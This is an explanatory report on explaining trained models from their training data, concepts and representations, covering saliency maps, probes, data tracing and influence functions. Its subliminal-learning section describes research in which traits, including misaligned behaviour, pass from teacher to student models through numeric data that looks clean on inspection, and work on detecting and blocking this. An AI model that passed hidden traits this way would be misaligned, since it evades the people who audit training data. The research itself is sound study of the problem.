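# Explaining a trained model's decisions from its training data, learned concepts and internal representations

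## What does it mean to explain a model's decision from its data, concepts or representations?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles, engineers collect photographs with known diagnoses instead of writing rules about borders and colours. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its outputs mostly agree with the diagnoses. The trained program may classify new photographs well, but nobody wrote the rule it applies, and what it learned is stored as a very long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what such a model has learned and why it produces its outputs.

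Researchers look for the reasons behind a decision at three levels: the data the model learned from, the human-recognisable concepts it has formed, and the internal numbers it uses to represent its input. A finding at one level usually does not settle a question at another, though it often appears to.

### From a photograph to a score

Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their output in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and then applies another simple rule. The weights are among the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards stay the same for every photograph. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular photograph are called its activations, and they differ from photograph to photograph. There can be many of them. For example, the image network that Huang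 and Chang (2025) analyzed in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* has 12 layers and keeps 768 activations for each small patch of the picture.

The training loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the known answers. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training procedure repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, an investigator can hold the parameters fixed and compute the slope of an output with respect to a pixel or an activation to learn how strongly the output would respond to a small change there.

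The last layer produces a class score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the model normally picks the answer with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers often prefer the raw score, because the probability of "melanoma" can rise only because the other classes' scores have fallen.

A list of 768 activations is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which to change the activations, such as raising the first by two for every one we lower the second. We multiply matching entries and add the products, written w·h, to measure how far a list of activations h reaches along a direction w. Directions matter because single activations seldom have a clear meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe units that respond strongly to several unrelated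 concepts, and directions across many units that track one concept fairly well. They consider the idea that concepts correspond to directions a good approximation in some settings, with known exceptions.

### Saliency maps

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier is a saliency map, a version of the picture in which brightness marks the pixels that most affect the class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built such maps from gradients. The score S is a complicated function of the image I, but close to a given image a straight-line approximation will do:

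S(I) ≈ g·I + b

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, computed in one backward pass through the network, and b is a constant. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest value among the colour channels, and drew the result as an image. Bright pixels show where a small change would move the score a lot.

These maps do locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, with a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had more supervision.

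The map does not show which property of the bright region the network responded to. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a picture of a dog with two heat maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) identifies the property in one case, where a network labelled an ox "dalmatian" and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A bright patch over the animal's hide would have fitted an explanation about colour or outline just as well. Similarly, if a ruler lies across the edge of the lesion in a skin photograph and the edge lights up, the network may have responded to the border or to the ruler. Because the map discards the sign of each slope, it also does not show whether the region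 counted for melanoma or against it.

Some of these maps may also not follow the network closely. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) cite earlier work in which networks with randomised parameters gave maps similar to those of the trained network. They also found that saliency maps failed to show people which cue a network relied on.

### Three levels and their questions

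Suppose the skin classifier flags a harmless mole photographed beside a ruler. Explaining this decision from the training data means tracing how the model came to behave this way. An investigator can search the training photographs for rulers, count how often they appear with melanomas, and estimate how the score would differ if the engineers had trained the model without certain photographs. As Barez and colleagues point out, such methods attribute the behaviour entirely to the data and ignore the computation between pixels and score.

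At the level of concepts, an explanation identifies which human concepts the model has formed. Kim and colleagues distinguish the space of pixels and activations, which describes the network's state, from the space of concepts such as "striped", in which people think. They treat an interpretation as a translation from the first space to the second, which may be partial. An analyst defines a concept by collecting examples, here photographs with and without rulers, and the concept need not be one of the labels that the network learned to give. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a skin-lesion network that formed such concepts. One unit responds to measurement scale bars and another to blue band-aids, and the network used the scale-bar unit slightly more for "melanoma".

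Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a name for it. In this report, a concept is always something a person can recognise and name. This narrower definition makes the word easier to use, but an investigator who works through a list of human concepts will miss anything else the network relies on.

Explaining a decision from representations means describing how the network arranges information about its input and what each layer does with that information. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained one skin-cancer network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with a fake microscope lens added to 40% of the melanoma images. The lens became a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label but isn't what the model should use. When they ran both networks on the same test images, the early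 layers of both carried information about the lens. Later layers of the ordinary network filtered it out, but in the other network the lens still accounted for a large share of the activations all the way to the score.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently. It sorts methods by whether they attribute an output to input features, training data or internal components, and argues that they all share a few techniques.

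### Four claims that people confuse

"The model uses rulers" is ambiguous. It can stand for any of these:

1. **Occurrence.** Rulers appear in the training data, perhaps more often beside melanomas than beside moles.
2. **Decodability.** The activations contain enough information to tell whether a ruler is in the picture. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the activations.
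3. **Sensitivity.** The melanoma score would change if the activations moved slightly in the "ruler" direction. A gradient measures this.
4. **Dependence.** This photograph got its verdict because of the ruler, and would have got another without it. To find out, one has to alter the property, either in the picture or by an intervention (a deliberate change to the activations), and run the rest of the network again.

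The experiments do not support the idea that establishing one claim on the list nearly establishes the next. For example, the fake lens never appeared in the training data for Rane and colleagues' ordinary network, yet the network's early layers carried information about it because the lens was in the test images. A property can therefore be decodable without having occurred in the training data.

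A network may not use information that a probe can decode from its activations, and it may use information that a probe decodes poorly. Huang and Chang found both cases in a network that counts black shapes on a grid and keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture. They ran it on a picture with two shapes and on the same picture with one shape removed, then copied the activations of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but the same copying had no effect. These results come from one network on artificial pictures, and the middle-layer result is less conclusive because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. The final-layer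 result is still enough to show that a probe's success does not establish that the network uses the information.

Similar cases occur in language models. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model itself got wrong. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that split a model's activations into many components and deleted some of them. Deleting components that mattered to both a probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the same number of components that mattered only to the probe.

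Researchers disagree about what sensitivity measures. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and they take the slope of the class score in the concept's direction as the answer to the second question. Barez and colleagues say that concept directions do not in general provide causal evidence about the concept's role in the computation. Both have a point. The slope shows how the score responds to a small change in the concept's direction, but not how it responds to a large one, such as removing a ruler from a photograph. Even if the slope is steep, a lesion that scores far above the threshold may still be classified as melanoma without the ruler.

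The clearest evidence that a model's decision depends on a feature comes from changing only that feature and checking whether the decision changes. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) ran this test on a market-approved melanoma classifier. They digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless moles. Without a bar, the classifier correctly labelled 87.9% of the moles as harmless. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. Because nothing else in the images had changed, the bar must have caused any change in a mole's classification. The experiment does not show why the bar had this effect. The classifier may have learned from its training images that scale bars accompany melanomas, or the bar may have interfered with the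 classification in some other way. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the training data or the activations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then gives reasons for another model's decisions. Those reasons may be convincing, but nothing ensures that they match what the other model computed. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

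An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race.

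Rudin concludes from such cases that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model. That seems too strict for most purposes. An explanation can omit nearly everything about a classifier and still be right about whether the ruler changed its decision.

It is hard to check whether an explanation is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies, which rest on differing assumptions. Researchers can inspect every activation, but they have no independent account of the model's reasons, in human terms, to compare an explanation against.

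### A toy network

In a network small enough to write out in full, the right answer is known in advance. The worked examples in later sections use an invented skin classifier of this kind. Each photograph has two yes/no properties, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: u, the lesion has an irregular border, and r, there is a ruler in the picture. The border is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and the ruler is a shortcut. The network has one hidden layer, between input and output, with two activations:

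h = (u + r, u − r)

The melanoma score is w·h, where w is a pair of weights. Two versions of the network differ only in these weights:

| | Weights w | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (2, −1) | u + 3r |
| Model B | (1, 1) | 2u |

Model A gives the ruler three times the weight of the border, and Model B ignores the ruler. The two models have the same hidden activations for every photograph, so any difference in their decisions arises after the hidden layer.

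## What does reading the training data reveal?

An investigator can check for a shortcut such as the ruler without inspecting the model's internals, by comparing how often melanomas appear in training photographs with and without a ruler. If the difference is large, a network could have lowered its training loss by relying on the ruler.

Counting how often a cue appears with each diagnosis doesn't show whether the network relied on it. Suppose every melanoma in the training photographs has an irregular border and a ruler beside it, and no harmless mole has either. The toy network's Model A then scores 4 on every melanoma and 0 on every mole, while Model B scores 2 and 0. With a threshold of 1, both classify every training photograph correctly. But on a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler, Model A scores 3 and Model B scores 0. The counts are the same for both models, so we can't use them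 to tell which one we have. We can also count only the cues that somebody thought to label.

### How often a model has met a fact

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models on English Wikipedia to study how recall of a fact depends on how often it appears. For each fact, such as that Boeing makes the 747, they counted the sentences that mention both entities under any of their usual names. They filled different answers into a statement of the fact and checked whether the model gave the true version the highest probability. The models recalled 79–89% of the facts with at least 1,024 matching sentences, but only 26–33% of the rarer ones.

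They also fitted a curve to these results, where x is the number of matching sentences and α measures how quickly a model learns from them:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

For the best model, α was 0.12, which gives about 12% for a fact with no matching sentences, 34% with ten and 49% with a hundred. The 12% may come from educated guesses, related facts or sentences that the count missed. The count can also include sentences that mention Boeing and the 747 without stating who makes the plane.

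*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the same link between frequency and recall holds across languages and appears early in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. But this link is a correlation. Famous entities appear in more sentences of every kind, and a frequency count can't show which of those sentences taught the model the fact.

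### Matching an answer to its sources

Instead of starting from a cue or a fact, one can start from something the model wrote and search for it in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of the models it supports, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It works in five steps:

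1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and that would stop matching if it were any longer. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or line break, or begin or end inside a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The tool multiplies the corpus frequencies of a stretch's tokens, so long stretches and rare words get low values. It keeps the lowest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
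3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with a standard search formula that rewards words in common with the question and answer.

The first step would take far too long if the tool scanned the corpus each time, so Liu and colleagues prepared a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match for the text that starts at a given token, the program looks up where that text would belong in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest opening with it. The search and retrieval take 4.5 seconds on average.

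When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool listed pages from the training data that contained the phrase. This shows only that the phrase occurs in the training data, which is the weakest of the four claims in the previous section. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

Another of their examples shows why the warning is needed. OLMo solved a combinatorics competition problem, and one line of its working, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears verbatim in the training data. The model may have reproduced that line, or it may have learned the calculation from many other examples and written the same text. We would expect the match in either case.

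The absence of a match is even weaker evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on seven-token snippets, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a percentage scale that measures how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable breaks the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many documents. Paraphrased prose would presumably go unmatched for the same reason.

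### Who can search the data

OLMoTrace can work for any model, but the person running it needs the training data. Few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute publishes everything OLMo learned from, and the research group EleutherAI published the corpus behind its Pythia models. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma models, but not their full training corpora, and the companies behind the leading commercial models release neither.

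Outsiders can still estimate some things about the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tries to infer from a model's internals how often a term occurred in its training data. For a relation such as "capital of", researchers fit a linear formula that maps the model's activations for a country to those for its capital, and measure how well the formula works. Estimates based on these measurements fell within a factor of ten of the true count about 30% more often than estimates based on the model's output probabilities alone. For counts of entity pairs, which matter most for facts, the estimates barely beat a simple baseline. The method also needs the activations, so it doesn't work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window or a paid interface, where they see only its outputs. If such a model recites a long passage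 from a book, it almost certainly trained on that passage, but failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that it did not.

### Removing the text and training again

Researchers can test directly whether a model needed some text by removing the text and training again. They train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, with the same architecture and settings, and compare them. They should also train a model with a random selection of text of similar size removed, because reducing the amount of data might itself harm the model.

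*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes such an experiment on grammar. The researchers removed the sentences containing a particular construction from the training data, trained new models on the rest, and repeated this for a wide range of constructions. They then tested whether the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. Accuracy generally fell only a little, even in small models, so the models can't simply have memorised the constructions.

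The models must have learned from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but still provide information about it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model prefer "the boy hurt himself" over "the boy hurt herself".

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena. They ranked the training sentences with influence functions, which estimate a sentence's effect on the model without retraining. They set aside the sentences that contained the phenomenon itself, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model. For every phenomenon, this reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the indirect evidence for a different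 phenomenon usually had almost no effect. Shared words explained little of the drop in accuracy. The influential sentences tended to share part of the phenomenon's grammatical structure, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

Indirect evidence is not always enough. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) filtered much larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens, to test influence functions. In their larger training runs, accuracy fell to around chance or below for three of four phenomena. With words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. They chose phenomena that seemed to depend on particular sentences, which probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier work.

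In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian. They made several versions of the Persian corpus, each missing different sentences about 500 facts, then tested the resulting models in Persian on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

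| Persian training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

The last row rules out the size of the corpus as the explanation. The third row shows a problem with counting entity pairs. Without a single sentence that paired, say, Einstein with Princeton, the model kept about two thirds of what it had gained from the Persian text. Oji and colleagues suspect that it pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences, and the results fit this. Among facts that the model got wrong in English, and so was unlikely to have carried over from English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian after the pairs were removed. That figure fell to 24.4% after every mention of the subject was removed,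 about the same as for the model with no Persian training. Most of what survived this stricter removal came from English.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both of a fact's entities, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and some wrong answers became correct. The researchers suggest that a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to answer Prague. Filtering can therefore change a score for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested.

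Retraining still gives better evidence of cause than counting or matching text in the training data, but each question requires a separate training run. Retraining also shows what a whole group of sentences contributed to an ability, but doesn't show which of them led to a particular answer.

### A preference hidden in numbers

All these methods assume that the relevant text is visibly connected to the behaviour. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues, from Anthropic, UC Berkeley and the research group Truthful AI, described a case with no visible connection, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that data acquires the trait.

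Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a Qwen model. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers and separators, and trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of them without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. With wolves as the animal, the share of answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best run with Qwen's standard opening instruction. But when they left that opening instruction out of the test, the same student said "wolf" only 12.9% of the time.

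Students can also pick up traits more serious than a favourite animal. Brodsky reports in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that Cloud's team also trained teachers to misbehave and had them write solutions to mathematics problems. Students trained on the filtered solutions gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The team checked some of the data by hand and found nothing related to the trait.

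In the original experiments, the effect depended on a shared starting model. Numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen. Cloud and colleagues supported this with a mathematical argument that if teacher and student begin with the same parameters, even one small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

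Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more concrete mechanism. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Learning to imitate those numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, which also represents the animal in the student. Another model arranges its activations differently, so training it on the same numbers won't necessarily shift it toward the animal.

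Preferences transfer much more readily when teacher and student start from the same parameters, but they can transfer without this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of transfers between small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended with a stronger preference than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and the median rise among those 97% was 35 percentage points. With different initial parameters and a different order of training data, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, in 14% of runs. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when they retrained all of a model's parameters. This is evidence against Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method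 that trains only a small add-on to the weights.

Tang and colleagues tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect survived, but in OLMo models only 5–36% did. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and changed which animal the models named as their favourite by excluding certain numbers from the training loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those built by the same recipe with a different random start.

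So a person who reads such a dataset line by line will find nothing, because no single line has anything wrong with it. The signal may be a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of lines, and its effect depends on the model that trains on them. A statistical check could detect the excess, but whoever ran it would also need the model to tell that the excess mattered.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that subliminal transfer also occurs beyond lists of numbers, in eight further training tasks, with uneven results. In a summarisation task, the student almost always acquired a preference for whales but never one for giraffes. The paper also presents a method that identifies and blocks such transfer without harming performance on the task. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait without using the training data, by comparing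 the changes in the student's weights with directions that represent words in the original model.

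## How is a decision traced to particular training examples?

Retraining a model without 60,000 sentences shows what those sentences contributed together. To trace a decision to a single example, we can leave out only that example, retrain the model, and measure the change in a chosen output. This change is called the example's leave-one-out effect. The output is usually the loss on a query, meaning the input and answer we want to explain.

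Testing every example by retraining the model without it takes one training run per example. One corpus discussed below has 365 million passages, and pretraining a single large language model can cost millions of dollars. Randomness is also a problem, because two runs on identical data end with different parameters if they start from different random values or process the examples in a different order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes how a newly trained model would behave on average without the example from how this particular model would have behaved. Finding out how a particular model would have behaved requires repeating its training run without the example and with every random choice unchanged.

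### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to deep learning to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The method calculates how the trained parameters would respond to a very small change in an example's weight, then extrapolates to the example's full removal.

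Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on an example z. Training on n examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss R(θ). The derivation has five steps:

1. Add a small extra weight ε to one example, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.
2. At the new minimum the slope must be zero, so ∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient.
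3. At the old minimum, the slope of R was zero. After a small movement Δ it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. If g is the gradient of the loss on z at the old minimum, then HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.
4. Set ε to −1/n. Removing the example moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹g.
5. Multiply this movement by the slope of the query's loss. If q is the gradient of that loss, then

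change in query loss on removal ≈ (1/n) q·H⁻¹g

A positive result means the query's loss would rise without the example, so the example helped. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign because it measures the effect of giving the example more weight. Other researchers measure the log-probability of an answer instead of a loss, so a positive score marks examples that make the answer more likely.

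The gradient g measures how strongly the example affects the parameters. It is large when the model fits the example badly, so outliers and mislabelled examples can have a lot of influence, while an example that the model already predicts confidently has almost none. H⁻¹ accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. One example can move them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. Finally, q weights these parameter changes by how much they matter for this query.

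Leaving out H⁻¹ can make a harmful training example look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and compared the full formula with a version without H⁻¹. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, simply because no pixel has a negative value. According to the full formula, many of the 7s were so unlike the test image that training on them made the model less confident that the test image was a 7.

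Koh and Liang also used influence to diagnose an error they had deliberately introduced. Their model predicted which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children who had not returned from the training data, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. When Koh and Liang traced one of these errors, they found that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The problem was not apparent from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child.

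### The average of four labels

We can check the formula by hand on a model that has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every input. The training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the labels, so the trained model predicts 4.

Suppose we remove the 10. The gradient of its loss at θ = 4 is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of every loss is 1, so H = 1. The estimated change in θ is ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a new prediction of 2.5. But if we retrain on 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts 2.

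The estimate falls short because it follows a straight line where the true path is a curve. With extra weight ε on the 10, the exact minimum is

θ = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

At ε = 0 this curve has a slope of 6, and the influence function uses that slope all the way to ε = −¼, which gives a movement of −1.5. The real curve gets steeper as ε falls, because the 10 supplied a quarter of the curvature that held θ in place. If we use only the curvature from the other three labels, which is ¾, the movement is −1.5 / 0.75 = −2, which matches the true change. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this correction as a one-step Newton update. When θ is the average of n labels and we remove one, the uncorrected estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change. With a million labels the gap is negligible unless we remove a large share of them at once.

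The last step of the derivation adds another straight-line approximation. For a query whose label is 2, the loss at θ = 4 is 2 and its gradient is also 2, so the estimated change in loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. That would leave a loss of −1, which is impossible. The true change is −2. The estimate still has the correct sign, which shows that the 10 was making this prediction worse.

### Avoiding the full Hessian

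For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and the time to invert it grows with p³. With a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries. Large networks also violate the assumptions of the derivation. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The loss is also flat in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. The formula then estimates how the parameters would shift to accommodate the example while both they and the model's outputs stayed close to their current values, rather than how the parameters would change if the model were retrained from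 scratch.

To save computation, Koh and Liang never write the matrix out. They need only the product H⁻¹q, which they multiply with the gradient of each training example. They approximate this product with an iterative procedure, which they run once for each query. Each step takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the procedure can take thousands of steps.

**Gradient similarity and TracIn.** The approach that takes the least compute drops H and scores each example by q·g, the similarity of the two gradients. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. That assumption does no harm in the averaging example, which has only one direction, but it made the results worse for the handwritten 7s, as we saw earlier.

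Gradient similarity does have a clear meaning for a single training step. A step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg, which lowers the query's loss by about η q·g. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these reductions over the training run, a method they call TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn follows every step and assumes that each step uses one example, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. In practice, researchers use a few checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

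TracIn score = sum over checkpoints t of η(t) q(t)·g(t)

As Barez and colleagues note, relying on a few checkpoints may make TracIn's estimate less accurate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which outliers with unusually large gradients got inflated scores. Dividing each gradient by its length removes this advantage. A more basic difference from the leave-one-out effect is that TracIn credits an example with a reduction in loss even if later examples would have produced the same reduction without it.

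*TRAK* (2023) introduced a way to shrink the gradients before dealing with curvature. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. The products of these short gradients form a small matrix that stands in for the Hessian and is easy to invert. TRAK then averages the scores over several trained models or checkpoints to reduce noise. A random matrix that shrinks gradients from 300 million numbers to 1,024 would fill more than a terabyte, so the software generates its entries as it needs them.

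*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for the models it analyses, that reducing gradients over d parameters to k numbers multiplies an example's influence on its own prediction by about k/d. If k is too small, TRAK may no longer distinguish an influential example from an unrelated one.

Grosse and colleagues kept the full gradients and simplified the curvature using a method called EK-FAC. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own block of the curvature matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that block would still have 10¹² entries. EK-FAC builds it from two matrices of a million entries each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This would be exact if inputs and gradients varied independently, but they don't quite. EK-FAC partly corrects for this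 by measuring the actual curvature along each direction defined by the two smaller matrices. Researchers fit the approximation once per model and reuse it for every query, but they still have to compute a gradient for each training example they want to score.

**TrackStar.** Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas. TrackStar processes each gradient in four steps:

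1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. Otherwise a few parameters with huge gradients would dominate.
2. Project the result randomly down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Apply a curvature correction, which also plays down whatever the queries have in common. If every query has the form "X is located in the following country", passages that merely resemble this template would otherwise rank highly.
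4. Scale the result to length one. Without this step, long irrelevant passages tend to come out on top because their gradients are large.

The score is the dot product of two processed gradients. The method computes and stores the training gradients once, and can then search them for any number of queries. Because the gradients are scaled, the score ranks examples but no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

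*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) scores training examples without using the Hessian. The method samples many slightly different parameter settings around the trained ones, favouring those that fit the data well, and records the losses on the training examples and the query at each setting. An example gets a high score if the query's loss tends to be low where the example's loss is low. The method is well suited to a small, targeted set of examples because it doesn't require fitting a matrix beforehand. When Kreer, Wu and colleagues presented the work in 2026, they said it was limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and data of about 50 million tokens, and lacked a clear rule for choosing the sampling settings.

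### Following the whole training run

An influence function uses only the final parameters, so it can't account for when an example was used in training, which can matter a great deal. Suppose we train the averaging model one label at a time with a learning rate of 0.1. If θ is 4, a step on the label 10 raises it by 0.6. Every later step shrinks the effect of that step by a tenth, whatever label it uses, so after 50 more steps only 0.003 is left.

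Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one long formula, in which each step turns the current parameters into the next ones, and differentiates the final parameters with respect to the weight of one example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that this method accounts for the learning-rate schedule and for when an example appears in training, and that it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss.

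Doing this directly would require tracking the parameters and curvature at every training step. The paper's method, SOURCE, instead splits the training run into a few segments. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, SOURCE assumes that the statistical properties of the gradients and curvature stay the same within each segment. The effect of a whole segment can then be computed with one formula.

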